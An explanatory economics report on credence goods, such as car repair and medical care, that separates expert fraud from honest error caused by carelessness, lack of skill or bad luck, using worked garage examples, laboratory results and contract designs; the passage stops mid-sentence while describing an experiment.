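# Honest misdiagnosis and deliberate fraud in expert services that clients cannot check

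## Why expert advice goes wrong: lying, carelessness, lack of skill and bad luck

A credence good is a service whose necessity or quality the client cannot judge even after receiving it. Medical treatment, car repair, legal work and financial advice are the standard examples. In this report, "client" means anyone who buys or relies on an expert's service, including patients and customers. Clients know that they have a problem or a decision to make, but not what to do about it, and they pay an expert partly to find out. People now bring the same kinds of question to AI systems, although whether an AI system can lie is debatable. Economists have studied these markets for half a century, focusing mostly on cheating. Experts can also give wrong advice in good faith, which still leaves the client's problem unsolved.

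The term "credence good" goes back to Darby and Karni (1973), in *Free Competition and the Optimal Amount of Fraud*. The economist Phillip Nelson had already sorted goods by when buyers discover their quality. A coat is a search good because a shopper can check the fit before paying, and a restaurant meal is an experience good because the diner judges it by eating it. Darby and Karni added qualities that "cannot be evaluated in normal use", as quoted in *Contesting Fake News* (Rehsmann, Roussillon and Schweinzer, 2023). Buyers can assess these qualities only by paying for further information. Darby and Karni's example was the removal of an appendix, which is the right operation only if the organ is diseased. The patient recovers either way and so cannot tell whether the operation was needed.

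Some economists also apply the term "credence goods" to products such as organic food, where buyers know what they want but cannot check whether they got it. Kerschbamer and Sutter (2017), in *The Economics of Credence Goods*, treat research on such products as a separate literature. Buyers of these products don't need a diagnosis, so the errors discussed here hardly arise.

### Diagnosis and treatment

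An expert service consists of a diagnosis, which establishes what the client needs, and a treatment, which provides it. One provider usually does both. Chiu and Karni (2020), in *Competitive Equilibrium Fraud in Markets for Credence-Goods*, look back on the 1973 paper and name two ingredients of the problem: the client lacks the expertise to assess the need, and it is cheaper to get diagnosis and treatment from the same place. A mechanic who has taken half the engine apart to find a fault can also fix it most cheaply. The person who decides what the client needs therefore earns money by selling it, which is the usual explanation for cheating. A second effect, which gets less attention, is that nobody else looks at the car, so a mistake in the diagnosis carries over into the treatment.

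*Credence goods in the literature* (Balafoutas and Kerschbamer, 2020) uses a leaking car radiator to explain the three ways in which a client can be badly served. Sometimes a new gasket, a cheap seal, is enough to stop the leak, and sometimes the radiator is broken and has to be replaced. A new radiator stops the leak in both cases.

- Undertreatment means providing a service that does not solve the problem. The radiator is broken, the mechanic replaces only the gasket, and after a few days the car leaks again.
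- Overtreatment means providing a dearer service than the problem needs. The gasket was at fault and the mechanic installs a new radiator.
- Overcharging means billing for more than the expert provided. The car needs a gasket and gets a gasket, and the bill lists a radiator.

A mistaken diagnosis can lead to overtreatment or undertreatment, but not to overcharging, because a mechanic knows which part she has fitted. Clerical errors aside, an inflated bill is therefore stronger evidence of dishonesty than an unnecessary radiator, which may result from an honest misdiagnosis.

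### Four causes of the same wrong recommendation

In one example of overtreatment, the gasket had worn out, but the mechanic recommended and fitted a new radiator. This could have happened in at least four ways.

| Cause | What happened in the garage | Does the mechanic believe her advice? |
|---|---|---|
| Lying | She found the worn gasket and recommended the radiator because it pays better | No |
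| Carelessness | She saw a wet radiator and looked no further | Yes |
| Lack of skill | She inspected everything and misread what she saw | Yes |
| Bad luck | She ran the right test correctly and the result was misleading | Yes |

An expert who lies commits fraud by recommending or charging for something that she believes the client does not need or did not get. The clearest evidence comes from services in which the diagnosis takes no work. Kerschbamer and Sutter describe an experiment with 348 undercover taxi rides in Athens. Three passengers at a time took the same route at almost the same time, one posing as a local, one as a Greek from out of town and one as a foreigner. Drivers took longer detours with out-of-town Greeks and foreigners than with locals, and they overcharged foreigners on 23% of rides, against 6% for Greek speakers. Ignorance of the city cannot explain these differences,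 since the drivers knew Athens equally well whoever the passenger was. Showing this took a comparison across hundreds of rides, because a passenger on one detour could not have known whether the driver was cheating or had taken a wrong turn.

The other three causes produce honest errors, which are wrong recommendations that the expert believes are right. Carelessness is too little diagnostic effort, the work of finding out what the client needs. Clients can rarely observe this work. A car owner in the waiting room, for example, does not know whether the mechanic spent five minutes or forty under the bonnet.

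Lack of skill means low diagnostic ability, which is how often an expert's diagnosis is right at a given level of effort. *The role of diagnostic ability in markets for expert services* (Liu, Rasch and colleagues, 2025) cites research showing that American radiologists' skill matters a good deal for how they diagnose pneumonia. It also cites a study that attributes much of the inappropriate prescribing of antibiotics in rural China to insufficient diagnostic knowledge. The paper notes that experts may not be aware of their limits on a specific task, in which case they can give wrong advice without lying.

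An expert who does everything properly can still be wrong through bad luck, because few tests are perfect. Diagnostic precision, the probability that the expert's finding is correct, depends on effort, ability and what the available tests can reveal. If the best test for a leak has a precision of 70%, a careful and skilled mechanic will still get three findings in ten wrong. Baumann and Rasch (2023), in *Second Opinions and Diagnostic Uncertainty in Expert Markets*, start from the premise that inappropriate recommendations may come from uncertain or inaccurate diagnosis, without any fraud.

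All three kinds of honest error can make a client's problem seem more or less serious than it is. Liu and colleagues distinguish false positives, where the expert diagnoses a minor problem as major, from false negatives, where the expert diagnoses a major problem as minor. An expert who acts on a false positive overtreats the client, and one who acts on a false negative undertreats them.

### What the client can see

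The owner who drives home with an unnecessary new radiator has a car that no longer leaks. The same would be true if the old radiator had been broken, and it is true whichever row of the table explains the bad advice. Similarly, Winand Emons observes in *Credence Goods and Fraudulent Experts* that new brake shoes work just as well when a garage fits them too early as when the old ones were due for replacement.

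*On Doctors, Mechanics, and Computer Specialists* (Dulleck and Kerschbamer, 2006), which gave the field its standard model, considers four combinations: the client needs either a minor or a major repair, and gets either a minor or a major one. Three of these leave the client satisfied. Only the client who needed the major repair and got the minor one discovers afterwards what he needed and what he received. As Chiu and Karni put it, clients can usually judge whether a service was sufficient, but they cannot judge whether it was necessary.

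Clients can at least notice undertreatment. An owner whose car leaks again after a new gasket knows that the repair did not work, but not why. The leak looks the same whether the mechanic missed a crack in the radiator or fitted the gasket to bring the owner back for a second, bigger job. A later problem is also uncertain evidence that the expert did anything wrong. Emons notes that a wisdom tooth may start to hurt although it was in perfect condition at the last check-up, and Kerschbamer and Sutter add that a car may break down a few weeks after a sound repair for unrelated reasons, or because the driver neglected it.

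Common precautions do not help much here. Dulleck and Kerschbamer open with the folk advice to have the mechanic put the replaced part in the boot of the car. That is a decent check on overcharging, since it suggests that she did replace something. But only someone who knows radiators can tell whether the old one was broken, and a mechanic who sincerely misdiagnosed it will hand it over without hesitation.

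*Reveal it or conceal it* (Bindra, Kerschbamer and colleagues, 2020) lists insufficient effort and incompetence, alongside intentional mistreatment, as sources of loss in these markets. The outcome for the client is similar whether a misdiagnosis came from too little effort or too little competence. The client either paid for a service too small to be worth its cost or bought a larger one than necessary and could have had the same benefit for less.

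The statistics that usually introduce this subject do not separate fraud from honest error. Dulleck and Kerschbamer cite an estimate from the US Department of Transportation that more than half of car repairs are unnecessary, as a sign that fears of fraud have some foundation. But that figure includes repairs that mechanics sincerely thought were needed. They also cite a Swiss study in which the average person was a third more likely to undergo one of seven major operations than a doctor or a member of a doctor's family. Surgeons may not try to sell needless operations to people who would see through them. But they may also examine colleagues more carefully, which would produce the same kind of gap without any lying.

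### Why carelessness is the awkward case

Bindra and colleagues use two standard economic terms to separate effort from competence. Insufficient effort is a moral hazard problem, in which one party makes a choice that the other cannot observe. Incompetence is an adverse selection problem, in which one party has a trait that the other cannot observe, so clients cannot pick out the good experts. Liu and colleagues say that the two look alike to the client, but they lead experts to behave quite differently because experts can choose how hard they work but not how talented they are.

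Carelessness resembles both lying and bad luck. Like the mechanic with the misleading test, the mechanic who glances at the wet radiator says what she thinks and wants to be right. But she chose to look for five minutes instead of forty, quite possibly because nobody was going to pay her for the other thirty-five. Her error was unintended, but her lack of effort was a decision, and it responds to money just as lying does. The two respond to different incentives, however. Equal markups, which give the expert the same margin on every service, remove her reason to lie about which one the client needs, but they do not by themselves give her a reason to find out.

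Carelessness is hard to separate from lying and from lack of skill. A mechanic who says the radiator has failed without looking at the car is claiming knowledge that she knows she lacks. If she bills for an inspection she never did, she is overcharging. An expert who accepts a job that she knows is beyond her has also made a choice, and skill itself depends partly on earlier effort. Liu and colleagues treat ability as fixed because they have in mind markets where clients need care immediately and experts cannot acquire the missing talent or experience in time. That assumption would be less plausible over a whole career.

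The literature does not always keep these cases apart. Balafoutas and Kerschbamer go too far when, in describing a model with imprecise diagnosis, they equate a lower willingness to follow the finding with a higher tendency to engage in fraud. A mechanic with a weak indication that the gasket is at fault may fit a new radiator to be safe and tell the owner exactly that. Similarly, Liu and colleagues report a European survey in which 26% of prescribers gave uncertain diagnosis as a reason they had prescribed antibiotics at least once in the previous week when they would have preferred not to. Some of those prescriptions were surely unnecessary, but it would be odd to count them as lies.

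### A garage in numbers

A small numerical example shows what a careful diagnosis is worth and who has a reason to pay for it. The figures come from *Diagnostic uncertainty and insurance coverage in credence goods markets. An experiment* (Balafoutas, Fornwagner and colleagues, 2023), which reports a laboratory experiment with 576 participants. The garage in the example is an illustration, and the unit of money does not matter.

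| Quantity | Value |
|---|---|
| Cost to the expert of a minor repair | 20 |
| Cost to the expert of a major repair | 60 |
| Share of clients who need the major repair | 40% |
| Value to the client of a solved problem | 150 |
| Value to the client of an unsolved problem | 0 |
| Cost to the expert of a perfect diagnosis | 10 |

The major repair solves either problem, while the minor repair solves only the minor one. Before the diagnosis, the expert and the client both know only that four clients in ten need the major repair. The expert can also buy a less precise diagnosis for less than 10, down to a free one that is no better than tossing a coin. The first two figures are the expert's costs. The prices the client pays are separate, and most of the problems start with them.

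Since a client has a 40% chance of needing the major repair, a mechanic who skips the diagnosis and recommends the minor repair expects to be right more often than not. If she skips the diagnosis and recommends the major repair, she expects that the client probably does not need it. This second kind of carelessness comes close to the definition of fraud, unless she recommends the major repair because a failed minor one would cost the client so much.

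### The usual assumption of perfect diagnosis

Most economic models of credence goods rule out honest error by assuming that the expert always knows the correct diagnosis, so every wrong recommendation is deliberate. Balafoutas and Kerschbamer write in their survey that most of the literature assumes diagnosis is perfectly accurate, and that in the large majority of studies diagnosis costs the expert nothing. Liu and Ma (2022) describe the field in nearly the same way in *Equilibrium Information in Credence Goods*.

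In a footnote to their 2006 paper, Dulleck and Kerschbamer set aside experts who differ in ability and experts whose effort nobody can observe, "not because we regard them as less important" but because the problems seemed less specific to credence goods. This reasoning has some merit, since employers cannot always observe effort either. The main model in *Doing Less for More* (Xu, Lim and colleagues, 2025) still assumes that experts have perfect information about the client's problem, and imperfect diagnosis appears only in an extension.

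There are few exceptions. In 2003, Wolfgang Pesendorfer and Asher Wolinsky built the first model of expert services in which diagnosis takes effort that the client cannot observe. Dulleck and Kerschbamer followed with a model in 2009, and Helmut Bester and Matthias Dahm with another in 2018. Liu and colleagues study experts who differ in ability, and Baumann and Rasch study second opinions when diagnoses can be wrong. Laboratory evidence came later. Balafoutas, Fornwagner and colleagues describe their study as the first controlled experiment on expert sellers in which diagnosis is not both free and perfectly informative.

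## Why rules that stop cheating do not produce a careful diagnosis

Most remedies for dishonest experts work by removing the reason to lie. The best known is the equal markup, which gives the expert the same margin on every service. Dulleck and Kerschbamer showed in 2006 that it keeps experts honest if clients can see which service they received. Their result assumes, among other things, that a mechanic cannot sell a repair without first finding out what is wrong with the car. If she can skip the diagnosis, equal markups no longer protect the client.

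### The equal-markup result

Dulleck and Kerschbamer work with four conditions:

- Homogeneity: all clients have the same chance of needing the major repair and put the same value on a working car.
- Commitment: a client who has heard the recommendation goes through with a repair at the same garage.
- Verifiability: the client can see and prove which repair he got, so the expert cannot bill for a major repair after doing a minor one.
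- Liability: the expert cannot get away with a minor repair when the client needs the major one.

If the first two conditions hold, either of the others is enough to eliminate fraud. With verifiability but no liability, equal markups prevent it. The expert posts her prices before she meets the client, and she will sell everyone whichever repair, major or minor, has the higher markup. Only when the markups are equal does she not care which one she sells, and the model assumes that she then sells the repair the client needs.

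Clients in the model know what each repair costs the garage, which the paper calls a very strong assumption. They can therefore tell from the price list which repair the expert is tempted to sell, and they will pay less when the prices reward cheating. With the previous section's figures, and with clients bearing the diagnosis cost of 10, a garage without competitors could earn 104 per client at equal markups, but only 80 at prices that tempt it to sell major repairs every time and 60 at prices that tempt it to sell only minor ones. The garage therefore earns most with prices that give it no reason to cheat. Competition reduces the markups to zero but keeps them equal.

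In this model, the client pays for diagnosis, including a fee for the expert's time, and no treatment can take place without a diagnosis. The expert therefore cannot keep the fee and guess. Dulleck and Kerschbamer call this assumption a shortcut for cases in which finding a fault and fixing it go together. That is reasonable for a broken part inside a gearbox, which the mechanic has to open anyway, but much less reasonable for a wet radiator.

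### A test with 936 participants

*The Economics of Credence Goods* (Dulleck, Kerschbamer and Sutter, 2011) tested the theory in a laboratory experiment with 936 students. Half played sellers and half played clients, for 16 rounds. Each client was equally likely to need a cheap or an expensive service, which cost the seller 2 and 6 points respectively. A solved problem was worth 10 points to the client. The experimenters switched four features on and off in every combination. Two were liability and verifiability. The others were reputation, which let clients recognise sellers they had dealt with before, and competition, which let them choose among four sellers.

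The results without reputation or competition are below. Efficiency is the share of the possible gains from trade that participants achieved. Undertreatment is the share of clients who needed the more expensive service but got the cheaper one.

| Safeguard | Clients who traded | Efficiency | Undertreatment |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 45% | 18% | 53% |
| Verifiability only | 50% | 16% | 60% |
| Liability only | 82% | 84% | ruled out |
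| Both | 82% | 81% | ruled out |

Verifiability had almost no effect, although in theory it should have worked as well as liability. One reason is that sellers chose equal-markup prices only about 4% of the time. Even at those prices, which gave them no financial reason to overtreat, they overtreated 40% of the clients who needed only the cheaper service. For example, a seller who charges 4 points for the cheaper service and 8 for the more expensive one earns 2 points either way, but a client with a minor problem keeps 6 points if treated properly and 2 if overtreated. Dulleck, Kerschbamer and Sutter think that some sellers disliked earning less than their clients and overtreated them to even out the earnings, since it cost the sellers nothing.

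Reputation also did little to improve treatment. With no other safeguard in place, it raised the share of clients who traded to 63% and reduced overcharging from 88% to 62%, but undertreatment stayed at 56%. Competition cut prices and raised that share to 73%, but efficiency was only 13%.

The rules of the experiment helped make liability look clearly best. Sellers under liability could not undertreat, and every seller learned for free and without error what the client needed. Dulleck, Kerschbamer and Sutter point out that outside the laboratory, experts have a reason to overtreat if clients can sue over insufficient service and diagnosis is imperfect.

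### The garage when diagnosis takes effort

Suppose the same garage charges 60 for the minor repair and 100 for the major one, a margin of 40 on each. The mechanic now bears the cost of 10 for a perfect diagnosis herself, and nobody can see whether she has done one. The table gives averages per client, and the last two columns exclude the penalty.

| What the mechanic does | Her profit | Her profit with a penalty of 50 for failed minor repairs | Client's gain | Total surplus |
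|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sells everyone the minor repair | 40 | 20 | 30 | 70 |
| Sells everyone the major repair | 40 | 40 | 50 | 90 |
| Diagnoses, then sells what is needed | 30 | 30 | 74 | 104 |

Selling everyone the minor repair solves six problems in ten, each worth 150 to the client, so the total surplus is 0.6 × 150 − 20 = 70. Selling everyone the major repair solves every problem and yields 150 − 60 = 90. With a diagnosis, which costs 10, the average repair costs 0.6 × 20 + 0.4 × 60 = 36, so the surplus is 150 − 36 − 10 = 104. This is 14 more than selling everyone the major repair, but the mechanic earns 40 by guessing and 30 by diagnosing.

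Bester and Dahm give the general reason in *Credence Goods, Costly Diagnosis, and Subjective Evaluation*. An expert who acts on what she already believes keeps the whole markup, while one who investigates keeps the markup minus the cost of her effort. Raising the markup does not change this. If diagnosis costs her 10 and the markup is 400, she earns 400 by guessing and 390 by diagnosing. A separate diagnosis fee of 10 does not help either, because she can charge it without doing the work. With a markup of 40, she then earns 50 by guessing and 40 by diagnosing. The client would pay the fee for a real diagnosis, which is worth at least 24 to him, but he cannot tell whether he is getting one.

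The failure penalty deters the mechanic from selling everyone the minor repair without a diagnosis, because four in ten of those repairs would fail, costing her 0.4 × 50 = 20 per client. But she can avoid the penalty, still without a diagnosis, by selling everyone the major repair, which never fails and still earns her 40. Raising the penalty from 50 to 5,000 would not change this. Clients get working cars, and if she had been selling only minor repairs, the total surplus rises from 70 to 90, but six in ten clients now pay for a radiator they did not need.

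The penalty also discourages fallible experts from following their own diagnoses. Suppose that the diagnosis is free and right nine times in ten. If a mechanic follows her findings, 4% of all her clients will need the major repair but get the minor one. The penalties cost her an average of 2 per client, so she earns 38, compared with 40 if she ignores her findings and always sells the major repair. The less skilled she is at diagnosis, the more she gains by ignoring her findings, and the penalty does not improve her skill.

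Some mechanics would do the diagnosis anyway. In the 2011 experiment, 27% of sellers with no safeguard gave clients the right service in every round, although cheating would have paid better. Conscience can make up for 10 points of missing profit, but the diagnosis then results from conscience rather than the equal markup. Some payment schemes do make diagnosis profitable. For example, a mechanic who charges a single price for whatever repair is needed, and faces a large enough penalty if it fails, saves money by not fitting unnecessary radiators.

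### Proof of work, separate diagnosticians and fraud law

If the client cannot check what the mechanic fitted, the most profitable plan at these prices is to fit a gasket and bill for a radiator, which earns 100 − 20 = 80. If she has to prove what she did, her profit falls back to 40 and she has no motive to overcharge. But this does not improve the diagnosis, even when the proof is better than a replaced part in the boot. Dulleck and Kerschbamer mention restorers of historic cars who photograph their work step by step. A restorer who misjudged the rust, or never looked behind it, can produce the same photographs as a careful one.

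Separating diagnosis from treatment is a stronger safeguard against cheating, because a diagnostician who sells no repairs earns nothing from an unnecessary one. This is the usual argument for keeping doctors and pharmacies apart. But if she gets a flat fee of 15 per car, she keeps all 15 when she glances at the radiator and names a fault, and only 5 when she does the full diagnosis. The fee makes her impartial but gives her no reason to be careful. The economist Asher Wolinsky warned in 1993 that such arrangements "would raise new problems regarding the proper incentives for the diagnostician" (quoted in Bester and Dahm). Bester and Dahm find that separation can work, but their scheme ties the diagnostician's pay to whether the treatment succeeds. Separation also duplicates work when a second garage has to take the engine apart again.

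Punishment for fraud deters lying only if someone can prove what the expert knew. A mechanic who never opened the bonnet knew very little. She can even recommend the major repair sincerely, because at these prices a client whose car nobody has examined gains 50 on average from the major repair and only 30 from the minor one. A prosecutor might show that she billed for an inspection she skipped, but would struggle to show that she lied about the radiator. It would also be hard to prove that a mechanic lied if she looked carefully and misread what she saw.

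A rule that punishes only deliberate lies can also give experts a reason not to find out what is wrong. If the garage earns more on radiators than on gaskets, a mechanic who inspects the car and finds a worn gasket must either accept the smaller margin or tell a punishable lie. If she does not inspect it, she can recommend the radiator as a precaution and keep the larger margin. Negligence law partly removes this incentive, because she can be liable for careless work whatever she intended.

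### How honest error gives cheats an excuse

When experts can make honest mistakes, one who knowingly sells an unnecessary radiator can claim to have misdiagnosed the problem. Economists therefore expected uncertainty to encourage fraud and make ratings less useful.

*Uncertainty and Reputation Effects in Credence Goods Markets* (Schniter, Tracy and Zíka, 2021) tested this online with 297 experts and 324 clients. Half of the clients had a high need, for which the expert's own service was best, and half had a low need, for which a cheaper do-it-yourself option was best. An expert earned 3 points from a client who bought her service and 1 point from a client who consulted her and chose the cheaper option. In the first version, the expert's test was always right and the services always worked. In the second, the test was right only 75% of the time. In the third, the test was always right but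 the services worked only 67% of the time. Clients in some groups could also rate their expert as satisfactory, neutral or unsatisfactory, and the next client saw the latest rating.

The table gives the share of experts who chose to recommend their own service even when the test showed a low need.

| | No uncertainty | Unreliable test | Unreliable service |
|---|---|---|---|
| Without ratings | 19.6% | 12% | 14% |
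| With ratings | 6% | 7.8% | 8% |

Without ratings, experts cheated less under uncertainty, the opposite of the prediction. Schniter and colleagues report in one version of their abstract that uncertainty reduced dishonesty, and in another that it had no effect on honesty. The second version fits the data better, because none of the differences between certainty and uncertainty is statistically significant. Schniter and colleagues suggest that experts may have felt sorry for clients who faced a harder choice, but the experiment cannot show whether they did.

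When the test was unreliable, clients with a low need who had bought the expert's service most often rated her as satisfactory, although she might have overtreated them on purpose. They were probably right to give her the benefit of the doubt. If the test is wrong a quarter of the time and 7.8% of experts cheat, roughly four in five recommendations of an unneeded service would come from a faulty test result. But this meant that the ratings did not separate the few cheats from the experts who had made an honest mistake.

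When the services were unreliable, clients punished experts for bad luck. A failed service lowered the chance of a satisfactory rating by 59 percentage points, although the failure was random and outside the expert's control. Clients were in turn about 60 percentage points more likely to consult an expert with a satisfactory rating than one with an unsatisfactory rating. They did not blame the expert in the same way when the do-it-yourself option failed.

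Ratings would probably do worse in a real garage. In the versions with reliable services, clients could work out from their payout that they had bought more than they needed. A car owner can't tell from a working car that the new radiator was unnecessary. Suppose again that a careful diagnosis is right nine times in ten. The careful mechanic sends 4% of her clients home with a car that still leaks, and some of them will complain. Ratings can deter the frauds that clients notice, but here they favour a colleague who fits a new radiator every time without checking, because she gets no complaints.

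Vranceanu, Lamiraud and Bouhlel (2026), in *Overpricing and Fairness in Markets for Credence Services*, also expected diagnostic error to encourage lying. In their model, experts sometimes mistake a mild problem for a severe one, so more of the clients who are told they have a severe problem actually get the expensive treatment. Clients should therefore accept a higher price for that treatment, which makes lying about a mild problem more tempting. The experiment tested error rates of 0%, 5% and 20% with 220 students, half of whom played experts. Experts who had found a mild problem called it severe about 68% of the time, whatever the error rate.

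Experts in both experiments could not choose how carefully to diagnose, so the results cannot show whether uncertainty makes experts careless. They do show that the possibility of error can hurt honest experts. In the study by Vranceanu and colleagues, clients were less willing to accept an offer at a given price when the error rate was 20%, and experts charged less. This happened even for mild problems, although a diagnosis of a mild problem was never wrong. One explanation in the paper is that clients had lost confidence in the experts' competence. Experts who truthfully reported a mild problem charged an average of 49 points in the error-free version and 34 in the 20% version. The average price charged by those who lied and then provided the cheap treatment fell less, from 68 to 58.

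## Contracts that pay for a diagnosis nobody can observe

A client who cannot see how carefully a mechanic looked for the fault can instead base her pay on which repair she chose and how it turned out. With the right payments, she earns more by finding out what is wrong than by guessing.

The wider problem is how to pay someone to become well informed. Lindbeck and Weibull's *Investment, rational inattention, and delegation* credits Demski and Sappington's *Delegated Expertise* (1987) with pioneering work on it. In standard models of hired agents, effort makes an agreed project more likely to succeed, but a pension-fund manager's main task is to choose the right investments. Bester and Dahm study the same problem for credence goods when the client can see which treatment he got.

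### One price for the whole job

In their model, the client has a minor problem with probability q and a major one otherwise. The expert can run a test that costs her c and is right with probability σ, which is above one half. The minor treatment costs her L and the major treatment H. If she tries the minor treatment on a major problem, it fails, and she has to provide the major treatment later. A solution worth v today is worth only δv later, where δ lies between 0 and 1, and the cost of the later treatment is discounted by the same factor. In the garage example so far, a failed repair has been final, which corresponds to δ = 0.

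The contract sets three payments:

- one for the major treatment;
- one for a minor treatment that the client reports as successful;
- one for a minor treatment that the client reports as failed, which also covers the major treatment that follows.

Bester and Dahm propose paying H + k for the major treatment and L + (1 − q)δH + k for the minor one, whether it succeeds or fails. Here k is the expert's margin, and (1 − q)δH is the average cost of redoing the job. An expert who guesses then earns k on average, whichever treatment she picks.

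A test changes her profit in two cases. With probability qσ, the problem is minor and the test shows it. She keeps the (1 − q)δH that she received for a second treatment nobody needs. With probability (1 − q)(1 − σ), the problem is major and the test misses it. She then has to spend δH after receiving only (1 − q)δH for it, so she loses qδH. In all other cases she provides the major treatment and earns k. Her expected gain from testing, before its cost, is

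qσ(1 − q)δH − (1 − q)(1 − σ)qδH = q(1 − q)(2σ − 1)δH.

She prefers testing to guessing if c is below this amount. The gain is largest when the two problems are equally likely, and it falls to zero when the test is no better than a coin toss.

In the garage example, q is 0.6, the repairs cost 20 and 60, and a perfect diagnosis costs 10. Suppose δ is 0.9 and the mechanic's margin is 40. She charges 100 for a radiator and 81.6 for a gasket, and the gasket price includes a new radiator if the gasket fails. Diagnosing gains her 0.24 × 0.9 × 60 = 12.96 before she subtracts its cost of 10, so she earns 42.96 by diagnosing and 40 by guessing.

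These prices are a kind of equal markup on the expected cost of the whole job. Under ordinary equal markups, the mechanic would receive separate payment for the second repair, so a wrong guess would cost her nothing. Bester and Dahm liken these prices to health systems that pay hospitals per case. They cite a proposal for a single price covering bypass surgery and all related care for 90 days, including readmissions.

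### The client's reason to misreport

The client could motivate the mechanic more strongly by paying her less after a failure than after a success. The difference between the two payments is then added to δH in the formula, and the sum is the mechanic's stake in getting the diagnosis right.

But only the client knows whether his car still leaks. If he pays less after reporting a failure, he will report one even when the gasket works. The payment after a failure must therefore be at least as high as the payment after a success, but no more than δv higher. If the difference were larger, a client whose car still leaks would report a success rather than pay for the radiator.

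Suppose waiting is a greater nuisance and δ is 0.5. The mechanic's stake must be at least 10/0.24, or about 42, to cover a diagnosis cost of 10. The obligation to do the second repair gives her a stake of only 30. A refund of 12 for failed gaskets would make up the difference, but everyone with a new gasket would claim it. The parties therefore have to go without the diagnosis, although it would raise total surplus from 90 to 104.

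The right plan for the garage depends on the cost of delay:

| Value of δ | Most efficient plan | Can the contract achieve it? |
|---|---|---|
| Above about 0.94 | Fit a gasket and see whether the leak stops | Yes |
| About 0.69 to 0.94 | Diagnose first | Yes |
| Below about 0.69 | Diagnose first | No |

Bester and Dahm prove that such contracts secure every worthwhile diagnosis only if δ is 1, meaning that delay causes no loss. Otherwise, the contracts fail for some intermediate diagnosis costs when the client's problem is hard to guess in advance, which is also when a diagnosis is most valuable. The best remaining option then is to choose one treatment without a diagnosis.

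None of this would be necessary if outsiders could verify whether the repair worked. The client could then pay the expert the full value of the solution, v or δv, minus a fixed amount. The expert would bear the full loss from any mistake, so she would diagnose whenever it was worthwhile. The model also keeps the commitment condition, although in practice a client might hear the diagnosis, leave without paying and have the work done elsewhere.

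### A diagnostician paid by results

Hiring separate experts for diagnosis and treatment solves the problem of false complaints, because the money the diagnostician loses after a failure can go to the mechanic instead of the client. The table applies Bester and Dahm's scheme to the garage with δ = 0.5. The fixed amounts are illustrative and only divide the surplus.

| Outcome | Diagnostician receives | Mechanic receives | Client pays |
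|---|---|---|---|
| Major repair | 10 | 60 | 70 |
| Minor repair, client reports success | 50 | 20 | 70 |
| Minor repair, client reports failure | −55 | 125 | 70 |

The client always pays 70, so has no reason to misreport. The diagnostician earns an average of 24 after paying for a perfect diagnosis, 10 by recommending the major repair to everyone and 8 by recommending the minor one to everyone. Her gain from diagnosing instead of always recommending the major repair is 14, which equals the increase in total surplus. The contract works for any δ and also with an imperfect test.

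The mechanic is the weak point because after a failure she receives 125 for work that costs her 50. This gives her a reason to fit the gasket badly or to bribe the diagnostician to overlook a broken radiator. Bester and Dahm rule out bad fitting by assuming that the minor treatment always solves a minor problem, and bribery by assuming that the two experts cannot make side payments. They also assume that separating diagnosis from treatment costs nothing. The diagnostician must be willing to risk owing 55 after an honest mistake.

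### Penalties and unequal margins

A failure penalty is simpler if a court can establish that the repair failed. *Diagnostic Uncertainty and Insurance Coverage in Credence Goods Markets* (Balafoutas, Fornwagner and colleagues, 2023) analyses this case in the theoretical companion to its experiment. Suppose the garage charges 60 for the minor repair and 80 for the major one, with margins of 40 and 20, and owes the client 50 if a minor repair fails. As before, a failed repair is final.

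The mechanic earns 20 if she sells everyone the major repair and the same amount, after penalties, if she sells everyone the minor one. Bester and Dahm's contract also makes these two guesses equally profitable.

She can also buy a diagnosis with any precision σ from 50% to 100%, at a cost of 40(σ − 0.5)². If the problem is minor, a correct finding earns her 40 instead of 20. If it is major, a correct finding earns her 20 instead of the 10 she would lose on a failed minor repair. On average, a correct finding is worth 0.6 × 20 + 0.4 × 30 = 24 more to her than a wrong one. If she follows her findings, her profit is

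20 + 24(σ − 0.5) − 40(σ − 0.5)².

This is highest when σ − 0.5 = 24/80 = 0.3, so her best precision is 80%. She gains 7.2 from the better findings, pays 3.6 for them and ends up with 23.6.

| Precision | Cost of diagnosis | Her profit | Total surplus |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0 | 20 | 80 |
| 60% | 0.4 | 22 | 86.4 |
| 70% | 1.6 | 23.2 | 92 |
| 80% | 3.6 | 23.6 | 96.8 |
| 90% | 6.4 | 23.2 | 100.8 |
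| 100% | 10 | 22 | 104 |

She stops at 80% because she receives only part of the benefit. A correct finding saves her and the client a combined 40 if the problem is minor and is worth a combined 110 if it is major, an average of 68. *Diagnostic Uncertainty and Insurance Coverage in Credence Goods Markets* (Balafoutas, Fornwagner and colleagues, 2020), an earlier version of the paper, gives a formula for the efficient precision. It yields 0.5 + 68/80 with these figures, which is above 1, so the efficient choice is a perfect diagnosis.

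A regulator who insisted on equal margins to prevent fraud would forbid these prices. The major repair would have to cost 100, and the mechanic would go back to selling it to everyone. The lower margin on the major repair works only with the penalty, because without a penalty she would sell everyone the minor repair and earn 40. Balafoutas and colleagues credit Dulleck and Kerschbamer's 2009 model with showing that experts need both the lower margin and the penalty before they will invest in a costly diagnosis.

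The size of the penalty matters too. If it were 20, the mechanic would earn 32 by selling everyone the minor repair and at most 22 with a perfect diagnosis. A penalty of 100 combined with a single price of 100 for either repair works better, because she earns 40 by selling everyone the same repair, whether minor or major, and 54 with a perfect diagnosis. Whoever sets the prices also needs to know how common major problems are. If only 20% of clients had one, a mechanic charging 60 and 80 with a penalty of 50 would earn 30 by selling everyone the minor repair and no more than about 28 by diagnosing, so she would guess even though a perfect diagnosis would still be efficient.

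In the 2023 model, diagnosis is free but can be wrong. Balafoutas and colleagues show that a higher margin on the minor service and a well-chosen penalty can make experts of every type follow their diagnosis whenever it is precise enough to be worth following. Raising the penalty helps if prices strongly favour the minor service, but it pushes experts towards overtreatment if prices favour that service only slightly.

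### What experts did in the laboratory

Balafoutas and colleagues tested the theory with students in Innsbruck, and the garage's figures come from that experiment. Half the students played experts and half played clients. Each pair met for one round at a time, over 24 rounds. The minor service always cost 60, while the major service cost 80, 100 or 120.

One group of experts received a perfect signal about the client's problem, and another received a signal that was right 70% of the time. Both groups paid for their signal automatically. A third group chose how much precision to buy. The first two groups can show whether experts use a diagnosis they already have, but only the third can show whether experts will pay for one.

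Experts with the perfect signal followed it in 76.8% of cases, and those with the 70% signal in 70.4%. Balafoutas and colleagues call this the rate of efficient provision. It measures whether the service matched the signal, which is not necessarily what the client needed. An expert who always follows a 70% signal scores 100% but gives three clients in ten the wrong service. An expert who ignores a perfect signal still scores about 60% by selling everyone the minor service, or about 40% by selling everyone the major one.

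Ignoring the weaker signal was not necessarily dishonest. Its precision was 70%, and following a signal is efficient here only if its precision is above about 65%, so there was little to gain from following it.

The experts who chose their own precision decided as follows.

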